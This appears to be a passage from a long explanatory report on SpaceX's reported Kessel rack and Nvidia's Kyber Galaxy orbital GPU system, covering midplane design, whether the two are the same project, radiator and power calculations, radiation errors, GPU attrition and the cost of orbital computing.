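If each Kyber midplane has 156 layers, Kessel's has 46% fewer and should be considerably easier to make. But SpaceX would have to fit the same number of pairs into about half the layers, using narrower traces or less space between them. Either change would weaken or disturb the signals, which could explain why SemiAnalysis linked the lower layer count to a better laminate.

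If each has 78 layers, Kessel's midplane is slightly thicker than Kyber's and has no advantage in layer count, though a Kessel rack would still need only one good board instead of two. Layer count then wouldn't explain the better laminate, but the switch trays might. Signals cross Kyber's switch trays through cables, which weaken them little. In the standard NVL72, they cross the trays through a circuit board, which weakens them more. If SpaceX keeps the standard trays, the midplane will have to weaken the signals less to compensate.

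Kyber's midplane is hard to make, and this is better documented than its layer count. Its traces are at most 25 micrometers apart, about a third of the width of a human hair, and the board covers nearly a square meter. The manufacturer has to keep each trace's electrical impedance within 5% of its target, because any mismatch reflects part of the signal. 龙 adds that the board combines M9 laminate and quartz cloth with PTFE, the plastic in nonstick pans.

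SemiAnalysis reported that these manufacturing problems had delayed Kyber by more than a year, to 2028. It also reported that Nvidia had canceled a substitute that would have joined two 72-GPU racks back to back with copper connections. Large cloud companies had objected to the unusual design and the extra work of operating it. SpaceX may be freer to accept an unusual rack because it would be designing Kessel for its own data centers and satellites.

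Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, treated Nvidia's reply that its roadmap was intact as a denial of the delay. James was more cautious, noting that Nvidia might have meant a roadmap it had already revised. Nvidia didn't mention the midplane or a shipping date in its reply, and it didn't answer follow-up questions. The reply therefore does little to refute a report that named a specific part and cause. But the reports of the delay and of the Kessel design both come from SemiAnalysis, so they don't corroborate each other.

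If the report is accurate, SpaceX has a tight schedule. It hopes to launch its first Starmind satellite in the last quarter of 2027, before Kyber's reported date. To put Kessel on that satellite, SpaceX would need a working midplane before Nvidia could ship racks with its own. A few good boards would be enough for the first satellites, even if the factory had to discard many others. Ground data centers would need far more. The 660,000 GPUs SpaceXAI planned to add in 2026 would fill more than 9,000 racks, each with its own midplane.

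## Kyber Galaxy, and whether it is Kessel under another name

SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX was replacing the NVL72's cables with a midplane. Three weeks later, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, an orbital NVL72 that also had a midplane instead of cables, and said it was designing the machine with SpaceX. Kessel and Kyber Galaxy may therefore be two names for the same project.

### What Nvidia is designing

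Like the NVL72 on the ground, Kyber Galaxy connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs into a single machine with NVLink. Nvidia (2026) calls the connection a "cableless NVLink midplane" in the summary of a technical post. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026), which draws on the same post, adds that the midplane links 18 compute blades and nine switch blades. The ground rack has the same number of compute and switch blades, which are also called trays.

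Nvidia expects up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite in NVFP4, its 4-bit number format. This equals the ground rack's peak with sparsity, so it doesn't allow for chips running slower in orbit. GeekRadar notes that Nvidia has given no results for sustained work on an operating satellite. The sustained speed could well be lower, because SpaceX plans an average of 120 kilowatts for AI1's computing payload. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) puts the ground rack's rating at 156 to 227 kilowatts.

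Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, told reporters that the space version was about a third the size and weight of the racks on Earth. TechSpot reports that it weighs about half a metric ton, which Buck compared to the payload of a typical commercial satellite. By these figures, the ground rack would weigh about 1.5 metric tons, and the weight per GPU would fall from about 21 kilograms on Earth to about 7 in space.

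Buck spoke as if the engineers had already cut the mass and volume to one-third, but Nvidia calls that a target in the technical post. According to GeekRadar, the target applies only to the computing package. TechSpot found it unclear whether the half ton also included the radiators, solar arrays and surrounding satellite hardware. The figure almost certainly excludes them, since Nvidia leaves the solar arrays and cooling to its partners.

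Some of the reduction may come from moving equipment out of the rack. The 27 trays in a ground rack take up only about half the cabinet's height, and power supplies fill much of the rest. A satellite still has to convert and distribute electricity, but its builder could count that equipment as part of the spacecraft. A higher voltage would also save weight, because it delivers the same power with less current and so needs less copper. Nvidia says that using 800 volts instead of 54 in its Kyber ground rack eliminates the need for 200-kilogram copper busbars, the thick bars that distribute power. Kyber Galaxy would save less this way because it needs far less power than Kyber.

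### The claim of "the same compute density"

Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space*, quotes Nvidia as saying that Kyber Galaxy has "the same compute density" as the ground rack in one-third the size. This can't be literally true if the computing power is unchanged. Compute density is computing power divided by volume, so the same power in a third of the volume means three times the density:

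| | Volume | GPUs | Peak (exaflops) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground NVL72 | 1 | 72 | 3.6 | 1 |
| One-third the size, same density | ⅓ | 24 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Kyber Galaxy as Nvidia describes it | ⅓ | 72 | 3.6 | 3 |

Nvidia probably meant the same amount of computing. The wording undersells the design, since packing the chips three times as densely is the harder achievement. At full power, the liquid cooling has to remove the same heat from a third of the space.

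### Changes for orbit

Nvidia also lists three changes unrelated to size. The first is radiation tolerance, the ability to keep working as high-energy particles pass through the electronics and gradually damage them. TechSpot mentions it but doesn't say what radiation dose Kyber Galaxy can withstand.

Kyber Galaxy is also supposed to recover from single-event upsets, which are errors that occur when a single particle strikes a chip, such as a stored 0 changing to a 1. The error may be harmless, but it can also corrupt a result or crash a program. GeekRadar notes that recovery brings the computer back into service, but that we can't tell from this how often work has to stop. Interruptions are especially harmful in a rack-scale system, because an error in one GPU can hold up the other 71 if developers split a model across all 72.

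The third change is the use of low-outgassing materials. In a vacuum, ordinary plastics, glues and lubricants slowly release vapor, which can condense on solar cells, camera lenses and radiators. The midplane presumably needs low-outgassing materials too, since its insulation contains resin.

The software changes much less. Nvidia is bringing CUDA, its programming platform for GPUs, and TensorRT-LLM, which runs language models efficiently, to the orbital system, so developers should be able to move a model from a ground rack to a satellite without rewriting it. Nvidia is also adding GeoNeMo, a set of tools that help AI agents analyze satellite data.

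Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no price, power consumption figure, or launch date more exact than 2027. SpaceX is the only named customer, though *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) reported that other companies' AI spacecraft could also use the system.

### Confusion with the Kyber rack

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX's 2027 Launch* (2026) lists 32 CPUs for Kyber Galaxy and describes it as a third the size of a Kyber rack on Earth. Nvidia lists 36 and compares the system with the Vera Rubin NVL72. The 32 is probably an error, since 32 CPUs wouldn't divide evenly among 18 blades. EconoTimes most likely compared the system with a Kyber rack because of its name.

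But the name does fit the layout, since Kyber has a midplane too. Nvidia says each Kyber chassis, the frame that holds the blades, has up to 18 compute blades. If each blade holds four GPUs, one chassis holds 72 GPUs, and a full Kyber rack of 144 GPUs needs two chassis. Kyber Galaxy has the same number of compute blades as one of these chassis, so it resembles half a Kyber rack fitted with the current Rubin GPUs. SemiAnalysis describes Kessel as a miniature Kyber, and that description would fit Kyber Galaxy equally well.

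### The three systems compared

Space-1 is a different kind of machine from the other two, since nobody has reported that it contains a full rack of GPUs. Kessel and Kyber Galaxy differ mainly in where they would operate and who reportedly designed them.

| | Space-1 module | Kessel | Kyber Galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, number undisclosed | 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs | 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs; also an NVL4-class version |
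| Connections | Fast link between CPUs and GPUs | Midplane instead of NVLink cables | Midplane instead of NVLink cables |
| Place of use | Orbit | Ground and orbit | Orbit |
| Named designer | Nvidia | SpaceX | Nvidia and SpaceX |
| Intended customers | Satellite and orbital data center companies | SpaceX | SpaceX first, possibly other space companies |
| Evidence | Nvidia's announcement | One SemiAnalysis report | Nvidia's announcement, with a statement from Musk |
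| First public under this name | 16 March 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

### Musk's statement in August

Musk announced the orbital NVL72 before it had a name. On 24 August, he wrote on X that SpaceX, "in partnership with Nvidia, has designed" a version of the rack optimized for space. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reproduced the post and reported that Musk called the design simpler, cheaper, denser and lighter than a traditional rack. Tom's Hardware noted that the launch target of late 2027 also came from Musk's post.

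Kessel is almost certainly the machine that Nvidia later named Kyber Galaxy. Both have the same partners, processors, satellite and launch year, and both are denser and lighter than the ground rack. SpaceX and Nvidia would also have little reason to develop two 72-GPU computers for the same satellite.

The two companies described the work differently. Musk described SpaceX as the designer and Nvidia as its partner, and wrote as if the design was finished. Nvidia announced that day that it and SpaceXAI "are working to adapt" its technology for orbit. In December, Buck called Kyber Galaxy "designed in partnership with SpaceX", which presents Nvidia as the main designer, while Musk spoke of "codesigning" it with Nvidia. Buck and Musk agree that the companies worked together, but each had an interest in emphasizing their own company's role, so their wording is weak evidence of who designed which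 part.

Musk's post also presented SpaceX as the designer of a modified NVL72 eleven weeks before SemiAnalysis reported on Kessel. If SemiAnalysis learned of the rack from someone at SpaceX or one of its suppliers, that person could easily have described a joint project as SpaceX's own.

### How much the similarities show

The most obvious similarity, the matching processor counts, is among the weakest evidence that Kyber Galaxy and Kessel are the same rack. Both designs start from the NVL72, so both would have 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs even if separate teams had developed them. The nine switch trays in each are also expected, because NVLink needs that many to connect 72 Rubin GPUs at full speed.

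The midplane is better evidence that Kyber Galaxy is Kessel, because replacing the NVL72's cables with one was a deliberate choice in both designs. Two teams could still have made that choice independently, since Nvidia had already shown a midplane for Kyber. Huang held one up on stage in March, according to Tom's Hardware.

However, Nvidia may not be able to use the Kyber midplane itself. If Kyber has slipped to 2028, Nvidia and SpaceX need a midplane for 72 GPUs that a factory can make sooner, and SemiAnalysis described Kessel's midplane that way. This argument relies on SemiAnalysis for both the delay and the description of the midplane.

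A detailed description of Kyber Galaxy's midplane would be much more decisive, but GeekRadar gives neither the number of layers nor the insulating material. If the midplane also had 84 layers of M10-grade material, it would be hard to believe that the boards were unrelated.

The timing also suggests a connection. SemiAnalysis published its report 20 days before Nvidia's announcement, when the design of Kyber Galaxy must have been well advanced. Board makers and other suppliers would probably have known about it by then. If Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are the same project, SemiAnalysis could have heard about it through them before Nvidia announced it.

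The different names are only weak evidence that Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are separate machines, because hardware often has both an internal codename and a product name. The Vera Rubin NVL72, for example, uses a rack design codenamed Oberon. Kessel could be SpaceX's name for a machine that Nvidia markets as Kyber Galaxy. The names Kessel and Kyber also both come from *Star Wars*, in which Kessel is a planet and kyber crystals power lightsabers. But SpaceX named its Falcon rockets after a *Star Wars* spaceship long before it worked with Nvidia on satellites, so it could have chosen the name Kessel without a link to Kyber.

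### One project, a shared design or two projects

If Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are the same project, that would explain their similarities and timing. The main evidence against this is that Tom's Hardware, relaying SemiAnalysis, described Kessel as a rack for both ground and orbital data centers, while Nvidia presents Kyber Galaxy only as an orbital system. In a building on Earth, SpaceX would gain little from radiation tolerance or low-outgassing materials, and it would have to replace the deployable radiators with ordinary cooling. So if the two are the same, either SemiAnalysis was wrong about the ground use, or the ground use it heard about was only testing.

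A shared design would fit the evidence better. SpaceX could use the same midplane and arrangement of trays in two versions, one with a conventional cabinet for its data centers on the ground and one that Nvidia and SpaceX have hardened for orbit. Kessel would then be the name of the whole design or of its ground version, and Kyber Galaxy would be the orbital version. Sharing the design would spread the cost of developing the midplane, a difficult circuit board, over far more racks than the first satellites need. It would also let SpaceX find faults in the midplane on the ground, where technicians can replace it.

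In August, Nvidia said the work for orbit would preserve "a common NVIDIA architecture" with its systems on the ground. This is compatible with a shared rack design but doesn't require one. Nvidia could say the same about an orbital midplane system and a standard cabled rack, because both would use the same processors and software.

The two projects may also be separate. SpaceX could be developing Kessel for its own data centers while helping Nvidia with an orbital system that other companies can also buy. It might want its own rack to keep more control over costs and suppliers, which an Nvidia product wouldn't necessarily allow. Several details in SemiAnalysis's report support this view, including its attribution of Kessel to SpaceX and SpaceX's plan to buy more of the parts itself.

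But if Kessel is meant for orbit, as reported, it is hard to explain why it and Kyber Galaxy would be separate projects. SpaceX would be preparing two 72-GPU racks for orbit, both with Rubin GPUs and a midplane, before it has flown one. It could be saving Kessel for later satellites, after Kyber Galaxy has flown on the first. By then, Nvidia expects to have newer GPUs, and SpaceX would have less reason to design a rack around the 2026 generation. Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are more plausible as separate projects if SemiAnalysis was wrong about the orbital use and Kessel is only for the ground.

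As of 5 December, neither Nvidia nor SpaceX seems to have said publicly how Kyber Galaxy relates to Kessel, and SemiAnalysis doesn't seem to have publicly equated them. The companies' silence means little, since they have no obligation to confirm a codename and only four days had passed since the announcement. SemiAnalysis's silence is slightly more informative, because if it believed it had revealed Kyber Galaxy three weeks early, it would have good reason to say so, though it may have told only paying clients.

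Kyber Galaxy is most likely the orbital version of the design that SemiAnalysis called Kessel. The argument that both names refer to the same orbital machine is fairly strong, because otherwise SpaceX would be duplicating a difficult and urgent project. There is weaker support for a separate ground version, since that claim depends entirely on SemiAnalysis. SpaceX could confirm the ground version by installing racks with a midplane in its own data centers.

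If this explanation is right, SemiAnalysis's description of Kessel as a SpaceX rack was incomplete. Nvidia would have helped design at least the orbital version, and probably the midplane that both versions share. Nvidia had spent years developing a midplane for Kyber, and knows best how much signal loss its NVLink chips can tolerate. SpaceX could still have led the work on the frame, the cooling connections and protection against launch vibration, where it has more experience.

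## What a satellite demands of the rack

A satellite's solar panels and radiators limit how fast a rack's processors can run, whereas a rack on the ground draws its power from the grid. Broken parts usually stay broken in orbit, without technicians to replace them. SpaceX's Starmind AI1 has room for 72 GPUs but little power or weight to spare.

### Why AI1 carries a whole rack

SpaceX says AI1 has a wingspan of 70 meters, a height of 20 meters once it unfolds, and a computing payload that draws 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. The satellite would orbit at 600 kilometers, according to TechSpot (2026). By comparison, the International Space Station generates about 120 kilowatts and measures 74 by 110 meters (Sahota, 2026, *Why Modern AI Racks Would Struggle in Orbit Today*).

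Most satellites are far too small for the full 72-GPU rack, and an imaging satellite that only analyzes its own pictures would have no use for more than four GPUs. At AI1's average of 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, a four-GPU module would draw about 7 kilowatts. Quartz (2026) reported that AI1's solar panels produce 250 watts per square meter, so the module would need about 27 square meters of panels and the full rack about 480.

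SpaceX wants to serve large numbers of chatbot users, and it could launch either one rack or 18 small modules to do so. The 18 modules would fly on separate satellites with slower links between their GPUs, and each satellite would need its own propulsion, flight computer and communications equipment. Space in the right orbit is also limited. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article on orbital data centers, explains that the orbits along the line between day and night are a narrow subset of low Earth orbit. A gigawatt of computing would take about 8,300 satellites of AI1's size, or 18 times as many with four GPUs each.

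The drawback of a large satellite is that one serious fault can disable 72 GPUs. SpaceX chose Nvidia's largest system, although two months earlier, in June, Nishball and colleagues thought operators were more likely to fly small, efficient chips like the ones in Tesla's cars than mainstream GPUs.

On SpaceX's August earnings call (SpaceX, 2026), Musk called the design a "radical simplification" of the normal NVL72 and said he expected to deploy it on the ground as well as in orbit. He said this three months before the Kessel report, so SemiAnalysis was not the only source for a rack that works in both places. This makes it considerably more likely that Kessel and Kyber Galaxy share a design.

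### Whether the orbital rack must run slower

The power figures for AI1 changed over the summer. In August, Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (2026) reported an average computing power of 175 kilowatts and larger figures for the solar array and radiators than in June. In the table, the June array figure comes from Quartz and the June radiator figure from Tom's Hardware.

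| | June | August | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average computing power | 120 kW | 175 kW | 46% |
| Solar array | 150 kW | 210 kW | 40% |
| Radiators | 110 m² | 158 m² | 44% |

Engadget confuses the NVL72 with the Space-1 module, so its details may be unreliable. But a simple reporting error is unlikely to have raised all three figures by nearly the same proportion, so SpaceX had probably enlarged the satellite. In June, Musk compared the payload to Nvidia's previous-generation GB300 rack, which draws about 140 kilowatts, less than a Vera Rubin rack.

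SpaceX still lists 120 and 150 kilowatts on its Starmind page, and its executives gave no power figure on the August call. The page may be out of date, because it still describes the satellite as open to chips from any vendor, which SpaceX ruled out in August. The latest average SpaceX itself has published is 120 kilowatts, and 175 kilowatts is a plausible newer figure.

The ground rack is rated at 156 to 227 kilowatts. With 120 kilowatts, the orbital rack would have 53% to 77% of that power, so it would have to run slower. With 175 kilowatts, it could match the lower rating but would have only 77% of the higher one.

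A rack running on less power would lose proportionally less speed than power. A chip's power consumption is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage, so over a limited range power varies with about the cube of speed. By this rule, a rack with 53% of its full power would run at about 81% of its full speed. The real loss of speed could be greater, because the memory and NVLink connections save less power when the processors slow down.

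AI1 also needs a battery. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit is in sunlight about 60% of the time, according to Nishball and colleagues, but one that follows the line between day and night spends at most 35 minutes a day in the Earth's shadow. Running the rack at 120 kilowatts for 35 minutes would take 70 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an electric car's battery holds. SpaceX could use a smaller battery if it paused the GPUs while the satellite was in shadow.

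Brian Sierawski, who directs an institute for space electronics at Vanderbilt University, told Sahota that powerful systems can suffer electrical arcing in the thin plasma around a satellite, which can destroy power electronics. High voltage makes arcing more likely, which limits how far SpaceX can raise the voltage to save copper.

### How large the radiators have to be

Almost all the electricity that the processors use turns into heat. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power *P* that a surface radiates:

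*P* = *εσAT*⁴

*A* is the radiating area and *T* is its temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity *ε* measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, for which *ε* is 1. The constant *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.

At 330 kelvins (57°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each side of a panel radiates about 605 watts per square meter. A panel radiating from both sides sheds about 1,210 watts per square meter, so shedding 150 kilowatts would take about 124 square meters of panel. The next table repeats the calculation for other temperatures and loads.

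| Panel temperature | Heat shed per m² of panel | Area for 120 kW | Area for 150 kW | Area for 175 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 827 W | 145 m² | 181 m² | 212 m² |
| 320 K (47°C) | 1,070 W | 112 m² | 140 m² | 164 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 1,210 W | 99 m² | 124 m² | 145 m² |
| 340 K (67°C) | 1,364 W | 88 m² | 110 m² | 128 m² |
| 360 K (87°C) | 1,714 W | 70 m² | 88 m² | 102 m² |

The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so raising that temperature from 300 to 360 kelvins halves the area needed. But heat flows only from hotter to colder things, so the coolant has to be hotter than the radiator, and the chips hotter than the coolant. Hotter chips waste more electricity and wear out sooner, so SpaceX has to weigh a smaller radiator against the life of the processors.

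The panels also absorb heat from outside. The Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter, and a panel edge-on to the ground at an altitude of 600 kilometers would absorb roughly 100 watts per square meter, counting both sides. The radiator for 150 kilowatts at 330 kelvins would then need about 136 square meters instead of 124. If the panel also turned one face fully toward the Sun, even a white coating that absorbed only 15% of the sunlight would take in another 200 watts per square meter, and the area would grow to about 167 square meters. Satellite designers avoid most of this solar heating by keeping the panels edge-on to the Sun.

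The reported radiator sizes fit these numbers. Ignoring absorbed heat, 110 square meters of two-sided panel would shed 120 kilowatts at about 49°C, and 158 square meters would shed 175 kilowatts at almost the same temperature. If the published areas counted both faces, the panels would have to run at more than 100°C, too hot to cool chips.

Other estimates are much less favorable. Sahota calculates that a 120-kilowatt rack would need 300 to 400 square meters of radiator. That area would be right for a panel radiating from only one side at about 4 to 24°C. Nishball and colleagues point out that the space station's radiators remove just 70 kilowatts with 325 square meters. But the station's cooling system also has to keep people comfortable, so its radiators run much colder than a computer's could.

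Weight is the harder problem. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that radiator panels made of lightweight carbon fiber could shed 170 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram, compared with about 13 for the space station's. It concludes that cooling is manageable and would make up 2% to 5% of an orbital data center's cost. But this conclusion relies on prototype materials, and nobody has yet deployed radiators this light at the scale a data center would need.

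### Half a ton out of about two

SpaceX gives AI1 a "vehicle efficiency" of 70 kilowatts per ton but doesn't define the term. If it means computing power divided by the mass of the whole satellite, AI1 would weigh about 1.7 tons based on its average power or 2.1 tons based on its peak.

Kyber Galaxy's half ton would then be 23% to 29% of the satellite's mass. The ground rack, at about 1.5 tons, would be 70% to 88% and leave too little mass for everything else, so AI1 needed a lighter rack.

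Even with the lighter rack, a 2.1-ton satellite would have only about 1.6 tons left for everything else. Forethought estimates that radiators for 150 kilowatts would take 0.4 to 0.9 tons of this. That would leave about 0.7 to 1.2 tons for the solar array, frame, battery, propulsion and lasers. The array would measure 600 square meters, so it could weigh no more than 2 kilograms per square meter, even if the other parts weighed nothing.

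If the rack turned out heavier than planned, SpaceX could launch a heavier satellite, but at a higher cost per GPU. Engadget reports that AI1 is already too big for the Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, and depends on Starship.

### Surviving the launch

During liftoff, the engines shake the rocket, and their noise is loud enough to make large panels vibrate. Sharper shocks follow when the stages separate and when the rocket releases the satellite. The greatest danger is resonance, which occurs when the rocket shakes a structure at one of its natural frequencies and small pushes build up into large movements.

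Engineers can stiffen the frame to move its natural frequencies away from the rocket's, but that adds weight. If a tray still rubs against its midplane connector, it can wear the plating off the contacts, and a connection that worked in the factory can fail in orbit.

A vibration test on the ground can find many of these faults, but Sahota notes that testing for space may need special equipment and can't reproduce every condition. The rack would also heat up or cool down whenever its workload changed or it entered the Earth's shadow. Circuit boards, chips and solder expand by different amounts, so repeated cycles can crack the joints between them.

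### Bit errors

Benjamin Lee, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Engadget that newer chips are more vulnerable to single-event upsets because their smaller transistors use less charge for each bit. Rubin's advanced manufacturing is therefore a disadvantage in this respect.

The rack's size adds to the problem because its GPUs have about 20 terabytes of memory, or more than 160 trillion bits. If one bit in every trillion flipped each day, a rate chosen only for illustration, the full rack would have about 166 errors a day, compared with about nine for a four-GPU module.

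Error-correcting memory can repair most flipped bits. It stores extra check bits with each block of data, which let the hardware find and reverse a single flip. It may not be able to correct several flips in one block, and it may not detect errors in the processor's circuits at all. An error in one of a model's parameters can distort every answer until the operator reloads the model.

Lee accepts that modern computers can handle bit errors but argues that constantly correcting them slows the work down. Shielding would reduce errors but add weight. SpaceX could also use radiation-hardened processors, but these are usually generations behind, Sierawski's colleague Michael Alles told Sahota. Neither company has suggested using them, and Kyber Galaxy relies instead on recovering from errors.

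Nishball and colleagues assume that radiation leaves 95% of an orbital data center's computing available at any time. To meet that level with a model split across all 72 GPUs, each GPU could be down for only about one minute a day, if the GPUs failed independently and any failure stopped the work. SpaceX can relax this requirement by running several smaller models side by side, so that an error stops only one of them.

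Radiation also causes lasting damage. It degrades the chips over the years, and a single particle can trigger a latch-up, a short circuit that persists until the power goes off and can burn out the part. Engadget reports that Google, which is working on its own orbital data centers, found that one of its AI computing trays could probably run reliably in orbit for five years. This is encouraging, but Google tested a different chip and a much smaller machine.

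### When nobody can replace a part

GPUs fail often even without radiation. According to Engadget, Meta found that hardware failures interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model as often as every three hours. Meta used about 16,000 GPUs, so the same rate in one 72-GPU rack would mean an interruption about once a month. A restart fixes many of these faults, but according to Nishball and colleagues, a person has to repair or replace 3% to 6% of the GPUs in a cluster on the ground each year.

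In orbit, those GPUs would be lost. Forethought expects a higher loss of about 9% a year, because it includes radiation and mechanical failures. The effect on one rack would look like this:

| Annual loss | GPUs left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until fewer than 64 are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 70 | 66 | 62 | 3.9 years |
| 6% | 68 | 60 | 53 | 1.9 years |
| 9% | 66 | 54 | 45 | 1.2 years |

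The last column matters because developers often split a model across a round number of GPUs, such as 64. The other eight of the 72 can serve as spares. If another GPU fails after the spares are used up, the operator has to rearrange the model across fewer GPUs or run a smaller model. The radiators and solar panels could still support 72 GPUs, so SpaceX would have paid to launch cooling and power capacity that was no longer being used.

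These figures are based on the assumption that GPUs fail one at a time, but four of them share a compute tray, and a leak or power fault there could disable all four. Losing one of the 36 switch chips would do less harm, reducing each GPU's bandwidth by about 3% if the software can redirect the traffic.

The midplane is a more serious risk because every tray depends on it. One broken trace would affect only the link between one GPU and one switch chip, but a crack or a loosened row of contacts could cut off a whole tray. A large enough fault could split the rack into groups of GPUs that can't communicate with each other. Neither SpaceX nor Nvidia seems to have said how much midplane damage the rack could tolerate.

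SpaceX will likely replace whole satellites. Lee expects operators to need new chips every five to six years, according to Scientific American, and the GPUs would be outdated by then anyway. Replacement works well if racks decline gradually, but it would be expensive if many failed in their first year, as they might if a batch of midplanes shared a hidden defect.

### What Starcloud's flight showed

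The best-known test of a data center GPU in space is still Starcloud's. In December 2025, a month after the launch, the company said its H100 had run Gemma, one of Google's open language models, and trained a very small model on Shakespeare's works. The flight therefore showed that a data center GPU can survive a launch and do useful AI work in orbit. Forethought mentions a Chinese group with 12 satellites that has run another language model, Alibaba's Qwen3.

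One working GPU is weak evidence about failure rates, though. If 9% of GPUs failed each year, a single GPU would have a 91% chance of lasting the year, and if half failed, it would still have a 50% chance. The H100 also comes from an older generation with larger transistors, so Rubin may have more bit errors.

The flight also didn't test the parts of AI1 that are hardest to build. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, while AI1's payload would average more than 170 times as much. Starcloud's satellite had no midplane or NVLink traffic between 72 GPUs, and it didn't need a radiator of more than 100 square meters. The first satellite with a full rack will have to test all of these together. Starcloud's flight can't establish whether orbital data centers will last as long as those on Earth, as the company expects.

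### What orbital computing would cost

Nishball and colleagues published a detailed cost model in June. For 2026, they compare a 30.5-kilowatt satellite carrying 16 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, from the Blackwell generation, with the same computers in a building on Earth. The satellite costs $4.1 million in total and the ground system $1.4 million. Spread over the life of the equipment, the costs are as follows:

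| Cost of one GPU for one hour | Orbit | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | $2.00 | $1.81 |
| Satellite and launch, or building | $6.29 | $0.36 |
| Operation | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Total (the parts are rounded) | $8.64 | $2.37 |
| Total including spares and downtime | $10.91 | $2.49 |

The computers cost nearly the same in both places. Most of the difference comes from the satellite, which lasts five years, while the building lasts 15. Investors also demand a higher return on an unproven technology, so Nishball and colleagues put the initial cost of capital at 15% for orbit and 10.3% for the ground. They get from $8.64 to $10.91 by adding 20% for spare GPUs and allowing for the 95% availability.

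Launch is the largest single item, at $1.6 million, but eliminating that cost alone wouldn't close the gap. The satellite would still cost $1.5 million, about four times as much as its share of a building. The total before spares would fall to roughly $5.40 an hour, more than twice the ground figure.

AI1 should do better than the satellite in this comparison. Nishball and colleagues give a Falcon 9 launch price of $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram. At that price, $1.6 million pays for about a ton, which implies that the satellite has about 30 kilowatts per ton. SpaceX's target of 70 kilowatts per ton would cut the launch weight per kilowatt by more than half. AI1 also spreads its fixed equipment over 72 GPUs instead of 16.

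In their main forecast, Nishball and colleagues expect orbital data centers to cost about 30% more than those on the ground by the early 2030s. They put cost parity at around 2040 in the text but in the "late 2030s" in the subtitle. They call this an optimistic case, and it assumes that launches, radiators and solar panels become much cheaper and that engineers largely solve the problems of radiation and GPU reliability by about 2040.

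Forethought expects cost parity sooner, within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule. It estimates that running one gigawatt for five years would cost $37.6 billion on the ground with grid power. In orbit, it would cost $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Forethought calculates that Starship could reach about $100 per kilogram if SpaceX flew each rocket ten times.

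The two forecasts differ mainly over how cheap the satellite can become. In the SemiAnalysis model for 2026, the satellite costs about $49 per watt, excluding its computers and launch. In Forethought's $250 case, everything except the computers, including launch, costs about $23 per watt. SpaceX builds Starlink satellites in large numbers, so it has a better chance than most companies of reaching the lower figure, but it hasn't published a price for AI1.

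Musk is more optimistic than either group. Forethought quotes him as predicting early in 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three". In its filing for the stock market listing in May, SpaceX set a long-term goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year. At 70 kilowatts per ton, that much computing would weigh about 1.4 million tons. Musk said on the August call that SpaceX was launching about 2,500 tons a year with Falcon rockets and hoped to exceed a million tons a year with Starship.

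His argument also depends on a shortage of power and data centers on Earth. Nishball and colleagues found that chips, not electricity, would be the main limit for the next few years, and putting computers in orbit does not make chips less scarce. They also modeled an "Elon Musk case", in which data center construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and Musk's planned chip factory succeeds. Even then, computing in orbit comes close to the cost of computing on the ground only in the early 2030s, several years after the first AI1 satellites are due to fly.

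## Buying Nvidia's chips instead of its finished rack

According to SemiAnalysis, Kessel would change both the wiring inside the rack and how SpaceX buys it. SpaceX would buy the chips from Nvidia and choose its own suppliers for most of the other parts. This could save money and let SpaceX adapt the hardware to its satellites, but SpaceX would also take over work and risks that Nvidia now handles for its customers.

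### From a chip to a working rack

Server makers number the stages of production. Chu and colleagues use L6 for a finished circuit board, L10 for a finished tray and L11 for a full rack. However, a Chinese article on Kessel, 格隆汇's *只买芯片不买整机！SpaceX能如愿“去英伟达化”吗？* (2026), uses L10 for the full rack.

The process starts with packaged chips. A Rubin GPU package holds two large pieces of silicon and eight stacks of fast memory on a common base. Outside factories make the package to Nvidia's design.

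Wistron and Foxconn mount two GPUs and one Vera CPU on a circuit board. Power reaches the board at 50 volts, and converters lower the voltage to 12 volts and then to about 1 volt. A GPU running at its maximum of 2,300 watts therefore draws about 2,300 amperes. At this stage, the manufacturers also attach the cold plate, a metal block that covers the whole board and has coolant running through it. In the previous generation, workers added cold plates later, during tray assembly.

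Two of these boards go into each compute tray, along with smaller modules for networking, storage, power and management. Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can assemble the trays automatically. Smaller manufacturers have one of the three do it or assemble the trays without automation.

Nvidia may control this stage quite directly. Before Vera Rubin's launch, Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers* relayed an unofficial report that Nvidia planned to supply its partners with finished, tested trays. By its estimate, the trays made up about 90% of a server's cost. It also said Nvidia was expected to hire the same three manufacturers, so its account is compatible with the later one by Chu and colleagues, in which Nvidia also sets the design.

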